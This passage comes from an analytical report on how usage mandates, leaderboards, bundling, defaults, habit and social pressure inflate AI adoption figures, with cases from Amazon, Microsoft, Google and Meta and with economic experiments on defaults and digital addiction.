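| Target of 200, Elena finds new uses | 60 | 140 | 200 | +280 |
| Target of 200, Elena only pads | 20 | 180 | 200 | −40 |

A target of 60 queries triples the benefit because it pushes Elena to look for uses she had not thought of. A target of 200 raises the count further but lowers the benefit. Her employer cannot tell from its records whether it gained 280 minutes or lost 40, because both appear as 200 queries.

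The target that works for Elena depends on how many good uses her job has for the product. A company that sets the same target for salespeople, engineers and administrators will set it too high for some of them.

The penalty at MedTech was small, but avoiding it took little effort. Someone who works 170 hours a month needs about three hours and 24 minutes to earn the 2% of pay they would lose. Faking all 200 queries takes less time than that if each one takes under a minute, and pasting in an old question takes seconds. The employee also fakes the queries during working hours, so the company pays for most of that time.

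### Tokenmaxxing

American technology companies had the same problem with tokens. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how some of them began ranking employees by token use on leaderboards in 2025, a contest that became known as tokenmaxxing.

A leaderboard can distort behaviour more than a quota does, even without a fine. Elena can stop padding when she reaches 200, but someone in a ranking can never safely stop, because colleagues can always overtake them. Tokens are also easier to run up than queries, because a worker can leave an AI agent reading old documents over lunch and use more tokens than anyone could by typing.

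Amazon is the best-documented case. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, March 2026) quotes Dina, a software developer whom Amazon expected to use a coding tool called Kiro. She said that Kiro often produced flawed code, which she had to correct or throw away, and that the work felt like "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". Using AI to fix its own mistakes also adds to the usage figures.

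Two months later, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported that staff were using an internal AI tool to automate unnecessary tasks. The accounts come from some employees of a very large company, and other Amazon developers may have found the same tools excellent. As Gong and colleagues observe, press reports can show that gaming happens but not how common it is.

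By June the trend had reversed. Constantin reported that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, that AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and that Meta was curbing what staff spent on tools from Anthropic and others. Uber and Walmart were also capping use. The main reason was cost, with the heaviest-spending firms paying $7,500 per employee per month. In July The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) likewise linked the change in incentives to rising bills.

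A cap does not show that AI had failed at these companies. If half of a firm's tokens go to valuable work and the other half go to a contest between colleagues, the firm gains by keeping the tool and limiting its use. Staff with a limited allowance have a reason to use it for the tasks where AI helps most, so a token used under a cap is probably better evidence of value than one used to climb a leaderboard. The cap would also reduce total use, and a reader who saw only the total might think the staff had lost interest.

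Amazon set out its new position on 27 October 2026 in revised guidelines for its software engineers. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reported that Terk Terkowitz, the senior Amazon engineer who wrote the guidelines, asks engineers to judge AI by its results for customers, the business and their teams. Terkowitz accepts token use, adoption and code activity as useful signals, but warns that making them targets may add cost or complexity. Engineers should also recognise when AI does not help, according to Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026).

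Amazon remained committed to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* quotes its prediction that "AI will be at the center of software engineering practice". The title of Tilo (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, shows that the company has also kept its usage metrics. Whether keeping them works depends on what engineers believe their managers do with the numbers. If they think a low token count will hurt them at their next appraisal, the count is still a target, whatever the guidelines call it.

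Sellers' adoption figures count required use along with voluntary use. Suppose a seller has ten customers with 1,000 employees each, and 30% of the employees choose to use its assistant, giving it 3,000 users. Four of the customers then set usage quotas, and the share of their employees who use the assistant rises to 90%. The seller now has 5,400 users and can report 80% growth, even though nobody finds the product more useful than before.

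### What a mandate can achieve

People may avoid a new tool for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Gong and colleagues list attachment to existing routines, reluctance to spend time learning, and fear that showing what AI can do will put one's own job at risk. At MedTech, these apparently kept most staff from using an assistant that could cut an hour's preparation to ten minutes. So a low rate of voluntary use can also be misleading, and staff may take a long time to adopt a useful tool by choice.

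A mandate gets people past the first attempt, and some then find their own uses for the product. After MedTech lowered its target to 100 queries, a quarter of active employees still sent more than 110 in a month. A small cluster stayed near 200, so the old target may have influenced some of them, but most could have stopped at 100 and some clearly had reasons to continue. Lowering the target did not discourage newcomers either, as first use rose briefly when branches made the change.

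The quota led even employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate to pad their usage. When the target fell, they cut their low-quality queries by about 38 a month, compared with 23 for other employees. A mandate therefore makes an employer's usage figures less reliable even for its most willing users.

The best way to test whether employees value a product they are required to use is to end the requirement. Suppose 150 of a firm's 1,000 employees use an assistant by choice, a mandate raises that to 900, and 500 are still using it six months after the mandate ends. The mandate may have introduced up to 350 people to a product they now choose to use, and the 500 users are much better evidence of value than the 900 were. If use instead falls to 160, almost all of the added use depended on the mandate and is little evidence of value. A firm that would rather not end its mandate everywhere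 could end it in a few randomly chosen departments and compare them with the others.

### Signs of compelled use

Outsiders rarely see an employer's instructions, but requiring people to use a product leaves signs. Each sign can have another explanation, so several together are stronger evidence than one.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| The number of users jumps in the month an order takes effect | A better version or a training course arrived at the same time |
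| Many people stop at or just above a round number | The product limits how much each person can use |
| Use surges before a deadline | The work itself has a deadline, such as monthly accounts |
| Many requests repeat or have nothing to do with work | People are retrying poor answers, or the employer allows private use |
| Use drops when the employer relaxes a rule | The employer capped spending, or staff moved to a rival product |
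| Almost everyone is active in a month but few on a given day | Many jobs need the tool only occasionally |

The most direct evidence that people were required to use an AI product is a rule that ties its use to warnings, fines, appraisals or a public ranking. Companies sometimes announce such rules with pride, and employees describe them to reporters. The date of the rule matters as much as the rule itself, because it lets a reader separate people who started using the product before the order from those who started after. At MedTech, 14.8% of staff had used the assistant before the order and 59.1% had by the end of June, so about a quarter of its users had clearly started by choice. Some of the other three-quarters may have wanted the tool too, but a reader can't identify them from the count.

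Only an employer's own records show repeated requests and clusters at round numbers. The employer can check for both in an afternoon. A journalist or investor can ask for the distribution of use per person instead of the average. If 50 workers send 200 queries each and 50 send none, the average is 100, the same as in a firm where use varies around 100.

Sellers could report separately on customers that set usage targets, if they know which ones do. Microsoft counts usage as high when more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month, whether the customer fines people for not using Copilot or its staff asked for the product.

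## Check whether people chose it or found it already there

A seller can gain users by putting its product where people already are, even if nobody orders them to use it. Some will then try an assistant they would never have looked for, and others will be counted as users without noticing that they have used anything.

Sellers do this in three ways, and each affects a different figure. One is bundling, which means supplying a product as part of a package that people want for other reasons. Bundling raises counts of seats and subscribers, because every buyer of the package gets a licence for everything in it. It does not by itself raise the number of active users, since a licence holder still has to open the product.

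A default is the option people get if they do nothing. A phone maker creates one when it preinstalls an assistant and ties it to a button. Installations rise at once, and the count of active users may rise too, since it can include people who pressed the button by mistake.

The third way is to add a feature to a service people already use. The user count can then approach the service's whole user base, especially if the feature runs automatically. Suppose an email service with 1,000 users starts showing AI summaries above long messages. In a month, 900 people see a summary, 200 click to read the rest of one, and 40 ask the service's AI assistant a question. The company could report any of these figures as its number of AI users.

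### Google+

Google ran the social network Google+ from 2011 to 2019. From November 2011, a Google+ profile served as the background account for YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other products, so many people got one when they signed up for something else.

In October 2013 Google+ had about 540 million monthly active users. That figure included people who had used it through other Google products, for example by commenting on a YouTube video or pressing the "+1" button, Google's version of Facebook's Like. About 300 million had used the stream, the page of posts that made Google+ a social network, which leaves 240 million, or 44%, who had not. People who commented on a YouTube video were presumably there for YouTube, so their comments are very little evidence that they valued Google+.

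Even the people who visited Google+ did not stay long. The measurement firm comScore estimated that the average user spent 3.3 minutes there in all of January 2012, compared with 7.5 hours on Facebook. Its rival Nielsen estimated about 7 minutes in March 2013, not counting phone apps. Both estimates predate the 540 million figure, and apps would have added some time, but neither the dates nor the apps come close to explaining a gap of more than a hundredfold.

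When The New York Times likened Google+ to a ghost town in 2014, Google replied that the service mattered more as a way to connect what Google knew about people across its services than as a competitor to Facebook. The 540 million figure was a reasonable count for that purpose. But it measured a benefit to Google, and readers had taken it as a sign that people liked the social network.

Google announced in October 2018 that it would close the consumer version of Google+. It cited low engagement, with 90% of sessions lasting less than five seconds, and also disclosed a design flaw that could have exposed private data. The 90% figure counts sessions rather than people, so some of the remaining 10% may have come from devoted users. Parts of Google+ were also good enough to outlive it, such as its photo service, which became a separate product, Google Photos, in 2015. No one could have identified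 those parts from the monthly total.

### Copilot in a package for employers

Microsoft's E7 is a current example of bundling. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that it would go on sale on 1 May 2026 at $99 per user per month. Microsoft lists four components: E5, which had been its most expensive Microsoft 365 subscription; Microsoft 365 Copilot; Agent 365, for managing AI agents; and the Entra Suite, which controls who can log in to what. E5 on its own has cost $60 since July, while Copilot costs $30 and Agent 365 costs $15.

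| What a firm wants | Price if bought separately | Extra cost of choosing E7 |
|---|---|---|
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | $9 |
| E5 and Agent 365 | $75 | $24 |
| E5, Copilot and Agent 365 | $105 | −$6 |

The firm in the second row did not set out to buy Copilot. If the Entra Suite is worth $14 a month to it, E7 is worth buying if Copilot is worth at least $10, a third of the $30 it costs separately. Each of the firm's workers then has a paid Copilot licence, just like workers at a firm that chose to buy Copilot separately.

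Discounts can narrow the gap further. Ingram Micro's *IM365 E7 Patner Playbook*, a sales guide for resellers, gives promotional prices for purchases of at least ten seats. A firm with E5 but no Copilot can add Copilot for $23 or upgrade to E7 for $30. A firm that already has both can upgrade to E7 for $7.

In July, Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats and, separately, "millions" of E7 seats, including 400,000 at the accounting firm EY. It did not say whether the Copilot total included the E7 seats. A Microsoft post the next day cited only the earnings call for the total and did not define a seat.

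Microsoft could reasonably include E7 seats in its Copilot total, because each one contains a full Copilot licence. "Millions" of E7 seats must mean at least 2 million. If the total includes them and none of those workers had Copilot before, E7 accounted for at least a fifth of the roughly 10 million seats Microsoft added that quarter. If they all had Copilot already and their employers upgraded them, E7 added no Copilot seats. If the total excludes E7, more than 30 million people had paid Copilot licences. *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* reports that E7 had grown from hundreds of customers to thousands by October, but Microsoft still described the seats only as "millions".

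Renewals will be more informative. Microsoft sells E7 at $99 on an annual commitment, so the first buyers on those terms will not decide whether to renew until May 2027. Even then, a firm that keeps E7 may be keeping it for E5. Microsoft could help by reporting what share of E7 workers use Copilot each week, alongside the same figure for firms that bought Copilot separately. If the two shares were close, bundling would have done little to weaken the seat count as evidence.

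Microsoft's description of its customers suggests why they might differ. The July post said the most common approach was still to "give everyone the same tool and let them figure it out", and that the organisations getting the most distinctive value started from how particular jobs work. On the October call, Nadella said IT departments typically fund the subscription for everyone, while usage-based charges bring in spending from business departments that is tied to the value they get.

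Spending that a department chooses would be better evidence than a seat the IT department handed out, but defaults affect spending figures too. Millward reported that from 1 December 2026 Microsoft would switch on usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business, the version for firms with up to 300 seats. The preset limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, though the resellers who manage these licences can lower it to zero. Nadella reported a 75% rise in customers using credits in October, before the change. The next such figure may include small firms whose staff ran up charges before anyone had looked at the setting.

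Microsoft has also built existing software into its AI product, the reverse of the usual practice. Nadella described the redesigned Copilot as having "all of Office built in", so someone might open it to edit a spreadsheet and never ask the AI for anything. When he reported the growth in daily users, he did not say whether the figure included such people.

### Copilot in subscriptions for the home

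Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025, according to CommsRoom's *ACCC says Microsoft misled 2.7 million Australians on Microsoft 365 upgrades*. It raised prices at the same time. *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the annual price in Australia rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family, increases of 46% and 29%.

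The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to the Federal Court in October 2025. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatically renewing plans that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. Startup Daily's *ACCC sues Microsoft, alleging it misled 2.7 million Australians on Microsoft 365* reports the ACCC's claim that subscribers could discover this plan only by starting to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds to those who moved to Classic.

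Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on 27 July 2026. It was concerned that customers may not have had clear information about their options when Microsoft changed the same two plans (*Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*, 2026). The CMA planned to spend the rest of 2026 gathering evidence and promised an update by the end of the year.

Whatever the court and the CMA decide, the case shows that people may renew without valuing Copilot. Suppose a subscriber, Mia, would pay up to A$200 a year for Word and online storage and nothing for Copilot. She renews at A$159 because that leaves her A$41 better off than cancelling. If she had known about Classic at A$109, she would have chosen it and been A$91 better off. Until she learns about Classic, she remains a paying subscriber to a plan with Copilot.

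Revenue has the same weakness. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from home subscriptions grew 24% while the number of subscriptions grew 7%, so revenue per subscription rose by about 16%. This is weak evidence that households will pay more for AI, because they were paying for a package that included it. Only subscribers who knew about Classic and turned it down showed that the version with Copilot was worth the extra money to them. Revenue growth slowed to 17% the following quarter, as last year's price rise began to drop out of the comparison.

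These subscribers did not inflate Microsoft's best-known Copilot figure, the January total of 15 million paid seats, because it left out consumer subscriptions (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). They matter for broader counts that include consumer products, such as the 150 million monthly users of all Microsoft's Copilots.

### Gemini, AI Overviews and Meta AI

Until January 2025, a firm on the Business Standard plan of Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, paid $12 per user per month and could add Google's AI assistant, Gemini, for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the plan's price to $14. A firm that had paid $32 thought Gemini was worth at least $20 per user. A firm that now pays $14 may only have decided that avoiding a $2 increase was not worth the trouble of moving its email. The change saved firms that wanted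 Gemini $18 per user, but it ended the most informative count Google had, the number of firms that paid extra for Gemini.

On Android phones, Gemini benefits from defaults. Samsung's Galaxy S25 opens Gemini when its owner holds down the side button. In March 2025 Google announced that Gemini would replace its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, on most phones, and in December it said the move would continue into 2026. Someone who has set kitchen timers by voice for years may therefore become a Gemini user without changing what they do. In September 2025 a US court barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini but let it keep paying for preinstallation. iPhone owners have to download the Gemini app, so the number who use it would be better evidence of choice than the app's billion monthly users.

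Users have to do even less to get AI answers in Google Search. Google launched AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. It offered no setting to turn them off, only a filter that people could apply after searching. In July 2025 it reported that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users. Google decided which searches got a summary, so people who searched with Google could hardly avoid becoming users of AI Overviews.

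At the same time, Google reported more than 100 million monthly users of AI Mode, a version of Search that answers in conversation and that people then had to select. AI Mode was new and Google was counting only users in the United States and India, so comparing the two numbers is not a fair way to measure how many people wanted AI answers. But the 100 million had at least opened AI Mode. Many of the 2 billion may have found the summaries useful too, since a good summary can save someone a visit to three websites, but a useful summary adds no more to the count than one that people scroll past.

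Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp for European users in March 2025. They could ignore the button but not remove it. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing WhatsApp's dominant position by adding an assistant that users hadn't asked for. The authority was concerned that Meta could turn WhatsApp's users into Meta AI's users without competing on quality.

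The dispute then moved to rival assistants. Meta changed its terms so that from January 2026 companies such as OpenAI could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it also intended to order interim measures. The terms matter as much as the button when interpreting Meta AI's user figures, because choosing Meta AI is weaker evidence of its quality if WhatsApp offers no other assistant.

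### An experiment on defaults

Someone who sticks with a default may prefer it, may want to switch but find it too much effort, or may never think about switching. Usage figures look the same in all three cases. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, distinguished these cases in a field experiment on Google and its smaller rival, Bing.

The researchers recruited 2,354 people in the United States who searched the web on desktop computers, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded each person's searches until two months after the first survey. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group, which they left alone, or to one of three other groups.

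| Group | What the researchers did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most people $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% of those offered $10 switched, and 33% of these kept Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

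In the first group, the researchers removed both the effort of switching and inattention, and almost everyone still chose Google, so neither was what kept most people with it. That looks like strong evidence of preference.

But the second group faced the same choice after two weeks with Bing, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with it. That is about 19% of everyone offered the $10, compared with 1.2% of people who chose without trying it. Of those who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. So people had preferred Google partly because they didn't know Bing.

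In the third group, some people kept Bing through inattention. Two weeks after the switch, Bing's share among people who had accepted the money was 60%, nearly twice the 33% who kept it when the researchers made them choose. After two months, about 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of these, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

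Allcott and colleagues also built a model of these choices, in which switching costs are close to zero and 34% of users are persistently inattentive. They estimated that making Bing the default on every desktop browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but lower consumer surplus, the benefit to users in money, by $73 per person per year. Users would lose out because many would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google. If switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs all disappeared instead, Bing's share would rise by only 13 points, from 11% to 24%, and users would gain $6 a year each.

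The participants were better educated and better paid than the average American adult, and people who take online surveys for money may respond more to a $10 offer. Google Search and Bing are also close substitutes. In the model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would accept $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. Many people feel more strongly than that about AI assistants.

Search also differs from most assistants because everyone who searches has to use some search engine, so they use the default unless they change it, while an assistant's button can sit untouched for years. The results therefore apply best where an AI product takes over something people already do, as Gemini does when it replaces Google Assistant, and less well to a Copilot button in Word.

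### Can people simply ignore it?

Companies can reply that building AI features into software people already use helps them find useful tools. Most people do not research software, and a worker who would never have bought an AI assistant may discover that a button in Word turns rough notes into a decent letter. Anyone who dislikes the feature can ignore it.

The Bing experiment supports the first half of this reply. Almost nobody chose Bing before trying it, but after two weeks a third of those who had switched wanted to keep it. If people are similarly wrong about AI assistants, placement will correct some of those mistakes, and requiring every user to seek the product out would leave many worse off.

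The second half of the argument is weaker. A button is easy to ignore, but ignoring a 46% price rise costs A$50 a year, and a summary at the top of the screen pushes down whatever the person was looking for. Some people also never consider whether they want a feature, so their silence doesn't show that they approve of it.

People's use of a feature is better evidence of its value if they could have ignored it. Suppose two assistants each have 300 regular users among 1,000 people. The first opens when someone presses a small button, and the second opens whenever someone starts a new document. All 300 users of the first pressed the button, but an unknown number of the second's users just didn't close it. People may come to like an assistant in either placement, but only the first assistant's count shows how many chose to use it.

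### Tests that separate choice from placement

The opt-out rate, the share of people who remove a feature, is the easiest test to run but also the easiest to misread. A low rate is evidence that people value the feature only when they know they can remove it. Suppose a plan like Microsoft's has 100 subscribers. Five begin to cancel and are shown a cheaper version without AI, and four of them take it. The opt-out rate is 4% of all subscribers but 80% of those who saw the option. Neither figure measures demand accurately, because the other 95 subscribers never saw the option and people who start to cancel are unhappier than the rest. Showing the option to a random sample of subscribers would give a much better estimate.

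A company can also turn the feature off by default and count who turns it back on. This undercounts the people who value the feature, since some of them may not notice that it has gone or know how to restore it. The company can avoid relying on either test by running several versions at once. Suppose an email provider assigns 3,000 customers at random to three equal groups and counts how many in each use its assistant in the third month.

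| Group of 1,000 | Users in the third month |
|---|---|
| Assistant on, with a setting to turn it off | 400 |
| Assistant off, with a setting to turn it on | 120 |
| Assistant on for a month, then everyone must choose whether to keep it | 250 |

The company would probably publish the figure of 400, but 250 is the best estimate of how many people want the assistant once they know it. The reply about discovery has merit, because 120 people found the assistant for themselves, 130 fewer than wanted it after a trial. Use by the remaining 150 people in the first group depends on the default.

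Allcott and colleagues considered a policy, much like the third group's, that would make Bing the default on new browsers and ask people to choose a search engine after some time. Their model predicts that Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points with almost no change in consumer surplus. An employer could do the same with Copilot by giving everyone a licence for two months and then renewing it only for workers who ask to keep it.

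Outsiders usually have to settle for counts of deliberate starts, when a person opens the assistant and asks it for something. For the email service above, that means counting the 40 people who asked a question rather than the 900 who saw a summary. A deliberate start can still be a mistake or a moment's curiosity, so the number of people who start on several days is a better measure. Google could report how many people choose AI Mode from the search page, and Meta could report how many WhatsApp users send Meta AI a question in more than one week of a month. Both numbers would be smaller than the figures the companies publish, and raising them would take a much better product.

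## Separate habit and social pressure from benefit

Even when people deliberately open an AI assistant every day, without an employer's rule or a preset button, their use can overstate what the product is worth to them. They may open it from habit, or stay with it because switching to a better rival would be a nuisance. They may chat for longer than they meant to and regret it. Or they may use it mainly because they are afraid of falling behind classmates or colleagues who use it.

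These causes inflate different figures. Regretted use mostly adds hours and messages, the trouble of switching adds renewals, and fear of falling behind adds users.

### The cost of leaving

A switching cost is the money, time or trouble it takes to move from one product to another. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) points out that assistants build up conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files, which make them harder to leave.

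Suppose Omar pays $20 a month for an assistant, and a rival at the same price would be worth $3 a month more to him. Moving his files and teaching the rival his preferences would take three hours, and he values his time at $20 an hour. He would need 20 months to recover the $60, so he stays. His renewals show he would rather have his assistant than none, since he could cancel at any time, but they don't show that it is the better product.

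People can find it easy to try a rival AI assistant and still find it hard to leave their current one. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and found that four in five had tried a second one. About 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that users typically keep two or three, and took this as a sign that switching is easy. But trying a second assistant takes only minutes, and giving up a year of stored history is harder.

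Zou also asked people why they used their main assistant. Those who mainly used Anthropic's Claude rated its fit with their needs at 4.0 out of 5 and habit at 3.3, the lowest habit score of any group. People who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching costs, yet they were the least likely to also use other assistants. They may be satisfied, or they may not have thought about switching, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

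### Why people stay longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it in both cases.

Their model describes a person looking through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, as two systems. The deliberate system decides whether to visit the platform by estimating whether the whole visit is likely to be worthwhile. Each item gives the person an average value of *v* for as long as they are interested. For each item, they also give up *W*, the value of what they could have done instead. After each item there is a probability *q* that they are still interested, so their interest lasts for 1/(1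 − *q*) items on average.

The impulsive system reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability *p*, an item appeals to it, and the person moves straight on to the next one before the deliberate system can decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. Once the person's interest has run out, moreishness keeps them there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs them *W* and gives them nothing. Adding the two parts of the visit together gives:

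Average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

When a product is hard to stop using, people have longer sessions but benefit less from them. A longer session can therefore mean either that the person stayed interested or that they couldn't stop.

One of the paper's cases sets *v* at 3 and *W* at 1. If *q* is 0.5, people want two items on average, and only moreishness changes from row to row:

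| Moreishness (*p*) | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions become three times as long and the benefit disappears. A company that could see only session length would think it was improving its product. Its figures are best at 0.8. Beyond that point, a visit would do the person more harm than good, so they stop coming.

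### Why returning users tell more than session length

More moreish content is not always worse, because people often find it hard to stop doing things they enjoy. Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case in which the value of each item rises with its moreishness, from 1 towards 1.7. People also differ in how well they could otherwise spend their time, with *W* spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Their equations give these results, with *q* again at 0.5:

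| Moreishness | People who visit | Items per visitor | Items per 100 people | Average benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 2.3 | 233 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.0 | 240 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 22% | 5.0 | 110 | 0.06 |

At first, session length and benefit rise together. Then people with better things to do stop coming, and those who remain stay longer. Items per visitor keep rising down the table while the average benefit falls almost to nothing. This decline shows up in the share of people who visit but not in session length, so Kleinberg and colleagues advise platforms to look at both. The total number of items is also a poor measure of benefit, since it is highest at a moreishness of 0.5, where people benefit less than at 0.25.

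This matters for figures such as OpenAI's 50% rise in messages per user over six months, or Microsoft's near-doubling of conversations per Copilot user. Such a rise is more encouraging if at least as many people keep coming back.

Sessions can also grow longer because a product takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that needs eight exchanges to produce a usable letter has the same fault, even if nobody struggles to stop using it.

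The advice to watch returning users relies on people foreseeing how a visit will turn out. If they expect to spend ten minutes and always spend an hour, they may keep returning to something that leaves them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that past use does not change what people want later. An earlier field experiment measured both habit and how far people fail to keep to their own plans.

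### Paying people to cut down

Economists describe addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something now makes people use it more later, and self-control problems, where people plan to cut down and then fail to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment to measure both. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then assigned two treatments at random and compared the people who received each one with those who did not.

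To measure habit, researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, most of that reduction had disappeared, but these people still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of about 8%. Some of their earlier use had therefore depended on habit.

To measure self-control, the researchers let people set daily limits, after which the app blocked whatever they were using. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of people set one, and use in the group offered limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks. Someone who was happy with all of their use would have no reason to pay for that.

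From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably led to larger reductions than the feature alone would have. But the estimate rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the American population.

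People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. The researchers estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus.

Overuse also inflates some adoption figures much more than others. If 48 minutes is 31% of someone's daily use, their total is about 155 minutes. Without self-control problems they would spend about 107 minutes and still count as a daily active user. A reader who suspects overuse should therefore discount hours and messages more than the number of users.

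### Products people use but wish did not exist

Fear of missing out can inflate the number of users. Suppose Nadia would prefer that a certain app did not exist, but all her friends use it. Compared with a world without the app, she is $30 a month worse off if she stays away, because she misses invitations and jokes, and $5 a month worse off if she joins. She therefore joins. She would want $25 a month to leave on her own, but would pay $5 a month for everyone to leave together.

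In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this situation a product market trap. They looked for it in 2023 among more than 1,000 American college students by asking TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on giving up the platform for four weeks.

| What would happen | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits and everyone else stays | would want $55 | would want $47 |
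| The user quits and the researchers ask other participating students to quit too | would want $39 | would want $37 |
| All participating students at the university quit together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The top row shows users' willingness to accept, the usual measure of what a product is worth to them. By that measure, about nine in ten users valued their platform. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone at their university, including themselves, quit the platform.

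The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would later make some of them a real offer at a random price and act on their answers. The researchers promised to carry out the collective version if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. The researchers also tested map apps, which people have little social reason to use. Users still placed a large positive value on these when everyone would have to give them up, so the method doesn't produce negative values for every product.

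The size of the trap is less certain. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the study of quitting. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it when asked directly, while 60% would have paid for one. For Instagram, 57% said yes to the direct question, more than the share who would have paid. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

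### Do these results apply to AI assistants?

Both experiments studied social media, not AI assistants. The overuse result would apply to assistants only if people spent more time with them than they had planned and wanted help cutting down. That is less likely when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, because they have a reason to stop once they have it. A social media feed supplies the next item without waiting for a request. An assistant is more like a feed when people use it for company or open-ended conversation, especially if it ends every reply by suggesting what to discuss next.

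The trap applies to AI products only if other people's use makes non-users worse off. Planning meals with an assistant doesn't harm the neighbours. But a student who doesn't use one may rank lower if all their classmates do, and a job applicant may lose out to people who can send five times as many applications.

Some parents seem willing to pay more for AI when more of their teenager's peers use it. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager, worth $60. Each parent named a price for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. The average price was more than 60% higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case. More than a third of what parents would pay in the 80% case therefore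 depended on how many other teenagers used AI.

The researchers told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had learned with AI did nearly 20% worse when tested without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, but were willing to pay almost exactly as much. In the main experiment, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

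The parents' higher payments are more likely to reflect social pressure than a belief that the product was good because other families used it. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change how parents rated its quality. However, this evidence concerns parents buying for their children rather than adults choosing for themselves. The researchers also excluded about half of the people they recruited for failing a question about how the pricing worked, and no money depended on the question about a world without AI.

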